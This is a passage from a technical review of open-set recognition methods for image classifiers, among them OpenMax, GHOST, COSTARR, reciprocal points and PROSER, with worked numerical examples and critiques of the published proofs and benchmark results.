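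Bakhtiarvand and colleagues' classifier had a closed-set accuracy of only 55% to 74%, depending on which seizure type they left out of training. On the rare types, average AUROC was 55% for MSP, 63% for MLS and 66% for the best score, which measures distance from the known classes in feature space. On the common types left out of training, every score had an AUROC between 54% and 58%, barely better than chance. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues call their classifier moderate rather than strong, so Vaze and colleagues would have predicted poor rejection. The recordings of rare seizures also came from people who were absent from training, so some of the apparent success may reflect differences between people rather than between seizures.

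## Calibrating a trained network's activations with extreme value theory

OpenMax, the distance-based method of Bendale and Boult, uses all the logits, whereas MSP and MLS keep only the highest probability or logit. A photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to raise the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, while those for birds and baseballs stay low. If an image has a high logit for "hammerhead" but lacks the rest of this pattern, the label is doubtful. OpenMax measures how far the logits are from the usual pattern for a class. If the distance is unusually large, it moves part of the class's logit to an extra "unknown" output.

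### How large is unusually large?

Every class has a few odd members, so we have to compare a new image's distance with the largest distances in the training data. Extreme value theory describes how these largest distances behave. If the distances are independent and each is below $t$ with probability $G(t)$, the largest of $n$ distances is below $t$ with probability $G(t)^n$, because all $n$ must be below $t$. As $n$ grows, only the shape of $G$ near its upper end matters.

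If $n$ distances are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest is less than $1 - s/n$ with probability $(1 - s/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-s}$ as $n$ grows. For $n = 100$ and $s = 1$, the exact probability is 0.366 and the limit is 0.368.

The extreme value theorem generalises this. If the largest value in a sample, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a distribution that isn't concentrated at a single point as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The normal distribution and others with similarly light tails lead to the Gumbel family, and distributions with much heavier tails lead to the Fréchet family. The Weibull family arises only from distributions with an upper limit. Pixel values are bounded, so distances between lists of logits also have an upper limit, which suggests a Weibull distribution. Bendale and Boult also cite earlier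 work on meta-recognition, which predicts a recognition system's failures from its scores. That work had found Weibull distributions in the final scores.

The theorem supports their choice only loosely. It gives a Weibull distribution for the gap between the largest value and the upper limit, but the curve in OpenMax starts at a minimum distance and has no upper limit. The theorem also describes the single largest value in a sample, whereas OpenMax uses the 20 largest. (The corresponding theorem for all values above a high threshold leads to another family, the generalised Pareto distributions.) The Weibull in OpenMax is therefore best seen as a flexible curve for the tail:

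$$F(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d - \tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

OpenMax fits the same curve as PI-SVM, but to distances $d$ instead of scores. The curve is 0 below the location $\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 1.5$, a distance of 10.5 gives 0.12, a distance of 12 gives 0.63 and a distance of 14 gives 0.94.

### OpenMax step by step

The network needs no further training. A developer first prepares a model of each class:

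1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. Average their logits to get the class's mean activation vector.
2. Compute the distance of each of these images from the mean, and fit a Weibull curve to the 20 largest distances. *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library* does the fitting and keeps track of any shifting or flipping of the data.

Bendale and Boult give the example of an ImageNet class in which the network correctly classified 1,224 of 1,300 training images, so the curve depends on the most distant 1.6% of those 1,224.

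For a new image, OpenMax then adjusts the $\alpha$ highest logits:

1. For each of these classes, compute the Weibull value $F_k$ of the image's distance from the class mean.
2. Multiply it by a rank factor $r_k$, which is largest for the top class, and remove that share of the logit. The logit $z_k$ becomes $z_k(1 - r_k F_k)$.
3. Add up the removed amounts, $\sum_k z_k r_k F_k$, to get the logit for "unknown".
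4. Apply softmax to all $K + 1$ logits. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose there are three classes and an image is far from all three class means. Its logits are 6, 2 and 1, the rank factors are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the Weibull values are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

| | Class one | Class two | Class three | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
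| Logit | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Softmax | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 | – |
| Logit after removal | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 7.00 |
| OpenMax | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.995 |

Softmax gives class one a probability of 0.976, but OpenMax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.995. If the image is instead close to the mean of class one, so that its Weibull value for that class is 0.01, the adjusted logit for class one is 5.94 and OpenMax gives the class a probability of 0.976. "Unknown" gets 0.013, even though the image is still far from the other two means.

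Line 3 of the second algorithm in the OpenMax paper has $e^{-(\cdot)^{\kappa}}$ where it should have the Weibull value $1 - e^{-(\cdot)^{\kappa}}$, so implementing it as printed reverses the effect of distance. In the example, OpenMax would then accept the distant image as class one with a probability of 0.95 and reject the typical one with a probability of 0.97. The paper's text specifies the Weibull distribution function, and the released code multiplies each logit by one minus the product of the Weibull value and the rank factor, as above. The printed rank factors are also one step lower, at 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which would give "unknown" a probability of only 0.80 in the first case.

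### Negative logits

Multiplying a logit by 0.1 lowers it if it is positive but raises it towards zero if it is negative. For a negative logit, the amount that OpenMax moves to "unknown" is also negative, so a large distance makes rejection less likely.

Suppose a developer subtracts 5 from each constant $b_k$ in the network's last layer. The logits in the example become 1, −3 and −4, and the softmax probabilities don't change. The class means shift by the same amount, so Euclidean distances and Weibull values don't change either. But OpenMax, which rejected the image with near certainty before the subtraction, now accepts it, giving class one a probability of 0.69 and "unknown" 0.06.

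Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the training loss doesn't determine which of the two versions a developer gets. Subtracting the lowest logit from all of them first would be a simple remedy. Both versions then have logits of 5, 1 and 0, and "unknown" gets a probability of 0.976. The problem may have been rare in the original experiments, since the ten highest of 1,000 logits are probably positive for most images. It's a bigger risk with only a few classes.

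### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network with an accuracy of about 57% on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their test set contained 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from 360 categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped between 2010 and 2012, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images so that a network would label them confidently, though people see nothing recognisable in them.

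With each method at its best threshold, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than thresholded softmax (4.3% of the test set) and 9,847 more than the network without rejection. Given AlexNet's accuracy, this implies that OpenMax was right on about 48% of all images and thresholded softmax on about 44%. OpenMax had an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same logits.

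The fooling images make the 4.3% hard to interpret. The process that generates them raises the logit of one class without raising those of related classes, a pattern OpenMax can detect. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax rejects fooling images much better than unknown classes. For two of the paper's fooling images, it reduced the probability of the wrong class from 1.0 and 0.98 to 0.00. But it raised the probability of "baseball" for a photograph of rocks from 0.15 to 0.17, and that of "streetcar" for a subway train, which was not a known class, from 0.52 to 0.64. OpenMax also rejected a photograph of a gyromitra, a mushroom among the known classes, that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.999.

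The OpenMax paper fits 20 distances per class because longer tails led to more rejections of known images as well as unknown and fooling ones. Adjusting more than the ten highest logits made almost no difference. The procedure sets these numbers and the threshold using a sample of images from unknown classes, so OpenMax still relies on some assumptions about what it will encounter.

### Does OpenMax bound the accepted region?

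Bendale and Boult present a theorem that thresholding the OpenMax probability of "unknown" limits open-space risk, measured in the space of logits. In their proof, they start from the fact that the Weibull value rises with distance from the class mean, and conclude that one minus the share of the logit that OpenMax keeps must fall with distance, as a compact abating probability model requires. This is the same reversal as in the printed algorithm, and it is easy to correct, since the share kept falls with distance in the working version.

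The next step is harder to repair. The proof treats the OpenMax probability as a monotonic function of the Weibull values, but that probability also depends on the logits. If no logit is negative, the conclusion still holds in the three-class example. At points far from every class mean, every Weibull value is close to 1, so class one loses nearly all of its logit. "Unknown" receives at least the amount class one loses and ends up with the highest logit.

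The conclusion fails when the logits are negative. For logits of −10, −20 and −30 and Weibull values of 1, OpenMax changes the logits to 0, −6.7 and −20 and gives "unknown" a logit of −33.3, so class one gets a probability of 0.999. Multiplying the original logits by ten moves the image much further from the means but brings that probability even closer to 1, so the accepted region is unbounded in this direction. The theorem needs an extra condition, such as non-negative logits.

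Bendale and Boult used a combination of Euclidean and cosine distance. They point out that cosine distance alone can't limit open space, because it compares only the directions of two vectors, and a vector can be very long and still point in the right direction.

### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd, Jain, Scheirer and Boult took a different approach in 2017 with the Extreme Value Machine (EVM), which uses the gaps between classes. As Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, describe it, the EVM picks a set of "extreme vectors" from each class's training examples. For each one, it fits a Weibull curve to the distances to the closest examples of other classes. The probability that a new input at distance $d$ from an extreme vector belongs to its class then has the form

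$$P(d) = e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and $\kappa = 2$, this is 0.94 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at 4 and 0.02 at 8. The Weibull has better theoretical support here than in OpenMax, because the smallest of many values that can't go below zero tends to follow a Weibull distribution. A threshold above zero also limits the accepted region to a ball around each extreme vector, whatever the signs of the logits.

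The size of the ball depends on where the other known classes are. If the nearest training examples from other classes to a cat are teapots, the curve may fall slowly enough that the model accepts a raccoon as a cat.

Rabinowitz and colleagues, who include Boult, list practical problems with both methods. A developer has to choose a distance measure and the number of extreme values to fit. A few outliers or mislabelled images can also distort the curve, because one bad image is a twentieth of the data when the fit uses 20 distances. Citing the evaluation by Bisgin and colleagues, they add that both methods do worse than some simple baselines at large scale. This claim is too sweeping for OpenMax, which did better than MLS at strict false positive rates in one of that evaluation's set-ups.

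### PostMax and feature magnitude

PostMax (Cruz, Rabinowitz, Günther and Boult, 2024) divides the highest logit by the feature magnitude, then uses extreme value theory to convert the result to a probability. If it uses the same curve for all images, the conversion makes the score easier to interpret but can't change how the images rank.

If the constants $b_k$ are zero, the division gives

$$\frac{z_k}{\lVert F(x) \rVert} = \lVert W_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

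where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector and the class's weights. The score therefore depends on direction alone. An image with a feature vector a thousand times as long as a typical cat's gets the same score if it points the same way, so PostMax doesn't limit the accepted region as Bendale and Boult wanted OpenMax to.

Dividing the logit by the feature vector's magnitude helps if unknown images have longer vectors than known ones. If both have a logit of 8, a known image with magnitude 20 scores 0.4 and an unknown one with magnitude 40 scores 0.2. But Vaze and colleagues found that unknown images have shorter vectors. An unknown image with a logit of 5 and a magnitude of 10 would score 0.5 and outrank the known one, although MLS would rank them correctly. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) make this objection to their own PostMax and conclude that a score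 should take the predicted class into account.

### GHOST

GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, replaces the Weibull curve with a normal distribution for each feature in each class. From the correctly classified training images, it computes the mean $\mu_{k,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,i}$ of feature $i$ in class $k$. For a new image with predicted class $k$, it adds up the deviations and divides the logit by the total:

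$$s(x) = \frac{z_k(x)}{\sum_i |F_i(x) - \mu_{k,i}| / \sigma_{k,i}}$$

Suppose a class has three features with means of 4, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A known image with features of 4.5, 0.8 and 0.05 is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations from the means, and dividing its logit of 8 by the sum of these distances gives a score of 5.7. An unknown image with features of 5, 1 and 0.6 is 1, 0 and 6 standard deviations away, so its logit of 9 gives a score of only 1.3. Its score is low mainly because of the third feature, which hardly varies within the class.

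GHOST has no tail size or distance measure to choose, and each training image has only a small influence on the means and standard deviations. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that GHOST's correct classification rate varies less across classes than that of MSP or MLS. With a large vision transformer, ViT-H, they set each method's threshold to accept 10% of NINCO, the hand-picked collection of images outside the ImageNet classes. The standard deviation of the rate across classes, divided by its mean, was 0.21 for GHOST, 0.45 for MSP and 0.50 for MLS.

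Their evidence that the features are normally distributed is weaker. They ran 1.28 million tests on ViT-H, one for each feature and class, and rejected normality in 2.79% of them. They regard this as consistent with a 95% confidence level, but they used Holm's correction, which is designed to keep the chance of even one false rejection low. If all the distributions were normal, they should have rejected almost none, not about 36,000. GHOST may work well anyway, since its score needs only a reasonable centre and spread for each feature.

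They also describe the score as consistent with formal open-set theory, arguing that confidence falls as the features move away from the mean. However, the logit can grow as fast as the sum of deviations. With one feature, a weight of 1, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the score for a feature value $u$ above 2 is $u/(u-2)$, which is 3 at $u = 3$ and 1.2 at $u = 12$ but never falls below 1. A threshold of 1.5 gives a bounded region, while a threshold of 0.9 accepts every $u$ above 2.

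### COSTARR

COSTARR is based on the idea that a classifier's small weights hide useful information, because a feature with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the logit, however unusual its value. COSTARR concatenates the feature vector with the weighted features and computes the cosine similarity between the result and the average of such vectors for the predicted class. It then rescales this similarity and the highest logit to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies them.

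If a class has weights of 2 and 0.1 and average features of 3 and 1, an average image has a logit of 6.1. An unknown image with features of 3 and 8 has a logit of 6.8, so MLS rates it as more likely to be known. Its weighted features, 6 and 0.8, have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the average 6 and 0.1. Including the unweighted features lowers the similarity to 0.75, or 0.87 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If logits run from 0 to 10, dividing them by 10 and multiplying by the rescaled similarity gives 0.61 for the average image and 0.59 for the unknown one.

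The weighted features may not be necessary. On NINCO with Hiera-H, another transformer, Rabinowitz and colleagues report an AUOSCR of 81.2% for COSTARR and 80.9% for similarity on the unweighted features alone, without the logit. On ResNet-50, the figures are 69.9% and 68.1%. Most of COSTARR's advantage on these networks therefore comes from comparing an image's features with the class average. Like PostMax, COSTARR doesn't bound the accepted region, because lengthening a feature vector doesn't change the cosine similarity and can't lower a positive logit when the constants are zero.

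### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives AUROC in per cent on NINCO, with the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the known classes. The GHOST figures come from a separate paper, but that paper's MSP and MLS results for the same two networks match those shown here to the nearest percentage point.

| Network | MSP | MLS | PostMax | GHOST | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 | – | 81.6 |
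| ConvNeXt-L | 79.9 | 76.5 | 81.7 | – | 86.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 83.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 89 | 87.5 |
| ViT-H | 82.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 | 91 | 89.6 |
| Hiera-H | 83.5 | 78.6 | 87.2 | – | 90.7 |

GHOST and COSTARR outperform MLS here by 5 to 12 points, which seriously challenges the view that a strong classifier with a simple score does about as well as anything else. But the networks are ordinary classifiers, so the result supports using a better score rather than special training.

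The COSTARR paper calls PostMax the previous state of the art and doesn't compare COSTARR with GHOST, although the COSTARR and GHOST papers share three authors. GHOST performs slightly better on both networks where the two methods can be compared. The gap is small enough that it might not appear on other data, and the methods perform about equally on OpenImage-O, a collection of varied web photographs.

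Simpler scores sometimes perform better. MSP outperformed PostMax on ResNet-50 by more than 4 points. On DenseNet-121, the network whose features failed the normality tests most often, MLS had an AUROC of 79% on the Easy classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, compared with 77% for GHOST. With ViT-H, KNN had 86% on the Easy classes and GHOST had 84%, but on the Hard classes KNN had only 70% and GHOST had 81%.

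COSTARR also does worst on the Hard classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues set each method's threshold on separate data, then measured the share of images it handled correctly. MSP beat COSTARR there by 1 to 8 points with all five networks. They discount this result because an earlier analysis found that more than 40% of the benchmark's ImageNet-based unknown images overlap with known classes. For two other datasets, Places and SUN, they inspected the images that COSTARR accepted and PostMax rejected, and nearly all of them resembled known classes. They don't report the same check for the Hard set.

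Overlap on that scale would affect every result on this part of the benchmark, including those of Vaze and colleagues. But a network must be able to tell some of the 40% from known images. If it couldn't, even a detector that was perfect on the rest would have an AUROC of only 80%, and GHOST reached 81% on the Hard classes and 84% on the Easy ones.

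## Shaping the feature space with prototypes, reciprocal points and margins

GHOST and COSTARR use the features that ordinary training produces. Other methods change the training loss so that known classes take up less of the feature space and leave room for unknown ones. In *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, Sun and Dong (2023) argue that rejection is difficult largely because the features of known classes spread into space that should be left for unknown classes.

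Cross-entropy doesn't prevent this spread. It depends only on the differences between an image's logits, so the logits of two cat images can be far apart without any penalty. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues use this argument against methods like OpenMax, which measure distance from class means even though the network wasn't trained to pull images towards them.

### Prototypes and fixed anchors

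A prototype is a point that represents a class. In convolutional prototype learning, which Hong-Ming Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network learns its prototypes together with its features. An extra loss term grows with the distance between each training image and the prototype of its class, which pulls the image towards that prototype. GCPL, one of the methods in the bird experiments described earlier, is the version with this term.

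In 2021, Miller and colleagues fixed the centres in advance. With $K$ known classes, the space of logits has $K$ axes, and they put an anchor $c_k$ for each class on its own axis, 10 units from the origin. If $z$ is the list of logits and $d_k = \lVert z - c_k \rVert$ is its distance from each anchor, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda d_y$$

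The first term is cross-entropy computed from distances, and it is small when the correct anchor is much closer than the others. The second term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, pulls the image towards the correct anchor. Suppose there are two classes, and an image of a cat is 3 units from the cat anchor and 13 from the dog anchor. The first term is about 0.00005 and the second is 0.3. At distances of 23 and 33, the first term is the same but the second rises to 2.3, so only the second term keeps the cluster tight.

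After training, each centre moves to the mean of the correctly classified training images. To test a new image, the system computes for each class

$$u_k = d_k\left(1 - \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}\right)$$

It picks the class with the lowest $u_k$, or rejects the image if that value is above a threshold. Miller and colleagues say this rule minimises open-space risk because inputs further from the centres are more likely to be rejected. The accepted region is bounded but can be very large. With a cat anchor at (10, 0) and a dog anchor at (0, 10), a point at (110, 0) is 100 units from the cat anchor and has a $u$ of 0.003. A point 4 units from the cat anchor, towards the dog anchor, has a $u$ of 0.009, so the distant point counts as the more typical cat.

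On TinyImageNet, class anchor clustering had an AUROC of 76.0%, compared with 60.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison, and its closed-set accuracy matched that of a network trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR+10, it scored 87.7%, below the 92.8% of a method that also learns to reconstruct images. Miller and colleagues suggest that the four known classes in CIFAR+10 provide too little data to learn rich features. Fixed anchors beat learned centres by about one point on CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet, which is less than the variation between splits. They also needed about half as many training passes, and their advantage grew with the number of known classes.

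Tight clusters don't help if unknown images land in the same place. Sun and Dong describe a method by Xia and colleagues that keeps the prototypes near the edge of the feature space, because known and unknown features tend to overlap at the centre. Reciprocal points serve the same purpose without a prototype for each class.

### Representing what a class is not

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, give each class a point that stands for everything outside it. The reciprocal point of "cat" represents non-cats, and training pushes cats away from it. If $P_k$ is the reciprocal point of class $k$ and $d_k(x) = \lVert F(x) - P_k \rVert^2$ is an image's squared distance from it, the class probabilities are

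$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{d_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{d_j(x)}}$$

The most likely class is therefore the one whose point is furthest away. (The original also has a scale factor and allows several points per class, which made little difference.) The loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\big(d_y(x) - R_y\big)^2$$

The network learns a margin $R_y$ for each class. The first term pushes cats outwards, and the second keeps them at roughly the same distance from their reciprocal point. The rejection score is the largest $d_k$, so an image close to every reciprocal point counts as unknown.

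Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, revised the method and called it ARPL. They divided the squared distance by the number of features $m$ and subtracted the product $F(x) \cdot P_k$, so that direction matters as well as position. They also replaced the penalty with

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{m}\lVert F(x) - P_y \rVert^2 - R,\; 0\right)$$

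This penalises only images beyond the margin and no longer pulls nearer ones outwards. Chen and colleagues expect the combined pressures to place the known classes around the edge of a bounded space and leave the unknown ones inside. This arrangement relies on unknown images having short feature vectors, as Vaze and colleagues found on CIFAR10.

### One raccoon under two rules

Suppose a network has two features. Cats lie on the line from (3, −2) to (3, 2), and dogs on the line from (−3, −2) to (−3, 2). The prototypes are at (3, 0) for cats and (−3, 0) for dogs. Each class's reciprocal point is on the other side of the origin from the class, at (−1, 0) for cats and (1, 0) for dogs.

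Each rule gets the strictest threshold that still accepts every cat and dog. The prototype rule accepts anything within 2 units of a prototype, and the reciprocal-point rule accepts anything with a squared distance of at least 16 from one of its points. The raccoon's features are at (1.5, 0). It is 1.5 units from the cat prototype, so the prototype rule classifies it as a cat. Its squared distances from the reciprocal points are 6.25 and 0.25, both below 16, so the reciprocal-point rule rejects it.

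| Input | Distance to nearest prototype | Prototype rule | Largest squared distance to a reciprocal point | Reciprocal-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, (3, 0) | 0 | cat | 16 | cat |
| Raccoon, (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | cat | 6.25 | unknown |
| Raccoon moved to (9, 0) | 6 | unknown | 100 | cat |
| Raccoon moved to (3, 1) | 1 | cat | 17 | cat |

The reciprocal-point rule does better when the raccoon lies between the known classes, but it fails at (9, 0), where the raccoon gets a higher score than any cat. The rule accepts everything far enough from the centre, so its accepted region is unbounded, the kind of region Scheirer and colleagues wanted to exclude.

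The margin doesn't prevent the failure, because it acts only on training images. Chen and colleagues prove that if both parts of the ARPL loss are at their minimum, all training images from the other known classes lie within $R$ of a given class's reciprocal point. They conclude that the rest of open space is bounded too, but the proof doesn't cover unknown images. When a training image lies beyond $R$, a training step pulls the image inwards but also raises $R$, so the limit isn't fixed either.

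Expanding the squared distance shows how close the 2020 method is to an ordinary classifier:

$$d_k = \lVert F \rVert^2 - 2\,F \cdot P_k + \lVert P_k \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving an ordinary last layer with weights $-2P_k$ and constants $\lVert P_k \rVert^2$. But the rejection score keeps the first term, so it equals the maximum logit of that layer plus the squared feature magnitude. For the raccoon at (1.5, 0), these are 4 and 2.25, which add up to 6.25. The same cancellation happens in ARPL.

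Any real change to the features must therefore come mainly from the margin penalty. Chen and colleagues' experiment on Air-300, a dataset they built with 320,000 aircraft images in 180 known and 120 unknown classes, supports this. Without the penalty, reciprocal points had an AUROC of 64.6%, well below softmax's 77.1%. A penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 raised AUROC to 83.1%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 lowered it slightly, to 81.7%, and reduced closed-set accuracy from 88.8% to 86.7%.

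### Placeholders between the classes

*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* keeps the ordinary last layer and adds a dummy output for unknown inputs. The method, PROSER, needs no images of unknown classes to train this output. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the loss for a training image is

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(f(x) \setminus y,\; K+1\big)$$

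Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, and $f(x) \setminus y$ is the outputs excluding the correct class. The first term pushes the correct class's output above the rest, and the second pushes the dummy's output above those of all the other classes, so the dummy should rank second for every known image.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for horse and 2 for the dummy. The two terms are 0.19 and 0.41. Raising the dummy's logit to 3 changes them to 0.36 and 0.17, which lowers the total from 0.59 to 0.53 if $\beta$ is 1. The dummy's logit acts as a rejection threshold that varies from image to image. If a photograph of a raccoon then has logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the known classes and 2 for the dummy, the dummy's logit is the highest and the system can reject the image.

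PROSER also creates artificial examples for the dummy. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) uses manifold mixup, which blends the activations of two images at a hidden layer. It blends only pairs from different classes and labels the results as unknown. This takes almost no extra time and pushes the boundary of each class closer to its own images.

In the two-feature example, blending a cat at (3, 0) with a dog at (−3, 0) in equal parts gives the point (0, 0). Every blend of the two lies between them, so training on blends can teach the network to reject the raccoon at (1.5, 0) but provides no example near (9, 0). In a real network, later layers transform the blend, so its final features may not lie on a straight line between the classes.

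### How much of the gain came from the loss

Miller et al. and both reciprocal-point papers compared their TinyImageNet results with the undertrained softmax baseline of 57.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better training.

The ARPL paper contains evidence for this. One table gives softmax an AUROC of 67.7% on CIFAR10, while the next gives a newly trained cross-entropy network an AUOSCR of 83.8%. AUOSCR can't exceed AUROC, so the new network's AUROC must have been at least 83.8%. ARPL's AUROC of 90.1% was therefore at most 6.3 points higher than the new network's, compared with 22.4 points higher than the softmax result in the first table. On TinyImageNet, Chen and colleagues report an AUOSCR of 62.3% for ARPL and 60.8% for cross-entropy, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 5.1 points. GCPL had 59.3%, and the 2020 version of reciprocal points had 53.2%.

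A larger network helped the 2020 method at least as much as the new loss did. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 68.8% with the standard small network and 80.9% with a wider and deeper one. For class anchor clustering, the AUROC was 71.7% with only the first term of the loss, which doesn't include the pull towards the anchors, and 77.2% with the full loss in the same experiment. About 14 of the 19.5 points gained over the old softmax result therefore didn't require that pull.

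Vaze and colleagues had already retrained an ordinary network and matched ARPL's strongest version. Van den Bergh and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, training networks from scratch with each loss under the same conditions. The next table gives their results in per cent, with cross-entropy first and ARPL second, using MLS as the rejection score.

| Test | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | AUOSCR |
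|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 97.0 / 97.1 | 96.6 / 96.8 | 94.4 / 94.5 |
| CIFAR+50 | 97.1 / 97.2 | 94.5 / 94.7 | 92.5 / 92.7 |
| ImageNet P1 | 77.4 / 78.2 | 98.5 / 98.7 | 76.8 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet P2 | 74.0 / 75.4 | 87.8 / 87.5 | 68.5 / 69.2 |
| ImageNet P3 | 85.7 / 86.5 | 87.7 / 87.6 | 77.9 / 78.4 |

They call the gains on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 consistent but negligible. The ImageNet gains are larger, but on P2 and P3 they come entirely from classifying known classes more accurately, since AUROC fell slightly. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss. On P2, replacing MSP with GHOST raised AUOSCR by 4.2 points for the cross-entropy network and 4.0 for ARPL. The two improvements were nearly independent, so a developer can combine them.

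ARPL had more trouble when Van den Bergh and colleagues trained Swin-B, a transformer, on P2. Training remained stable for the network but not for the reciprocal points, and ARPL's accuracy and AUOSCR were much lower than those of cross-entropy. Scores that use feature magnitude recovered most of the lost AUROC but couldn't correct the misclassifications. The experiment also used a different optimiser, AdamW, so it doesn't show whether the transformer or the optimiser caused the problem. Either way, the published ARPL settings may not work when a transformer replaces a ResNet.

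Neural collapse may explain why ordinary networks caught up. If real networks move towards it, longer training produces some of the tight clustering that prototype losses impose directly. This is still a guess, because nobody in these comparisons tracked both clustering and rejection during training.

### Where these losses may still help

The strongest evidence for reciprocal points comes from fine-grained recognition, where all the classes are variants of one thing. On Air-300, with the same network for every method, they raised closed-set accuracy from softmax's 85.7% to 88.8% and AUROC by 6 points. Adding prototypes raised accuracy to 89.0% and AUROC to 84.1%. GCPL uses prototypes alone, and its AUROC of 79.1% was higher than softmax's, but its accuracy of 84.5% was lower.

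Later tests of ARPL on fine-grained classes gave mixed results. Of the three fine-grained datasets that Vaze and colleagues used, ARPL beat MLS only on cars. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared ARPL with cross-entropy on P2, whose known classes are 30 breeds of hunting dog, using five scores. At a false positive rate of 1%, ARPL had a higher correct classification rate with all five. With GHOST, for example, the rate was 34.5% for ARPL and 30.3% for cross-entropy. At a false positive rate of 10%, ARPL was behind with four of the five. The ImageNet results have no error bars, so ARPL's gain at the 1% rate could be partly luck.

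These losses don't necessarily help much when there are few known classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have only four known classes, but ARPL gained almost nothing on them and class anchor clustering did comparatively badly. There is also little evidence that the losses help on small datasets. On ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 known classes, some with as few as five training images, reciprocal points raised accuracy from 37.8% to 39.0% and AUROC from 53.3% to 55.1%. That AUROC is still close to chance.

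Some of ARPL's apparent successes count as failures in open-set recognition. Chen and colleagues trained it on the handwritten digits of MNIST and reported that it accurately detected the photographed house numbers of SVHN as unknown. They attributed this to the difference between black-and-white and colour images. But the house numbers show the same ten digits, so an open-set classifier should have classified them by digit rather than rejected them.

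### Confident mistakes on overlapping classes

When the raccoon's features are at (3, 1), among the cats' features, both rules accept it. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that prototype and clustering methods fail on such inputs because they depend on distance. EGUR-A, the 2026 method with four local checks, addresses the same confident mistakes but still compares distances in feature space.

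Zhao and colleagues instead test how a network's output changes when they disturb its weights. They train an ordinary classifier, make seven or nine copies, and add random noise to the weights of each. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the original list of class probabilities and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average over the noisy copies, they compute

$$\mu(x) = \big\lVert g(\bar{f}(x)) - g(f_\theta(x)) \big\rVert, \qquad g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

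They call $\mu$ the predictive uncertainty, but in their data it is higher for known inputs than for unknown ones, so the method rejects inputs with a low $\mu$. Their explanation is that noise changes the outputs for known inputs in a predictable way, while the changes for unknown inputs average out to about zero.

The function $g$ may account for part of the difference. It is very steep near 0 and 1, so a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 changes $g$ by 4.6, whereas a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 changes it by only 0.4. A high $\mu$ can therefore simply reflect high initial confidence, in which case a raccoon that the network confidently calls a cat would pass as known. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that $\mu$ works poorly when classes overlap, and they add two more stages:

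1. The inputs already rejected for their low $\mu$ serve as examples of "unknown", and the original training data as examples of "known". A statistical classifier trained on both then checks the remaining inputs.
2. The inputs that this classifier rejects join the "unknown" examples. A decision tree trained on the enlarged set checks whatever is left.

They tested the method on SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA, three datasets from industrial control systems, with half the classes unknown. It outperformed OpenMax, PostMax and three other methods on most measures. But it needs a batch of test inputs that already includes unknown ones, and any known inputs with a low $\mu$ become wrongly labelled training examples for the later stages. Zhao and colleagues also chose the noise level and the threshold on validation data that contained a fifth of the examples from each unknown class, which a developer would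 not have in deployment.

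## Rejecting what a model reconstructs badly or finds improbable

A network trained to separate cats, dogs and horses may discard a raccoon's masked face and ringed tail because they don't help with that task. If the raccoon's features fall among those of cats, any test based only on those features will accept it as a known class. Several methods therefore check how well a model of the known classes fits the whole image.

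The usual model is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder $f$ compresses an image $x$ into a short code, and the decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

$$R(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert$$

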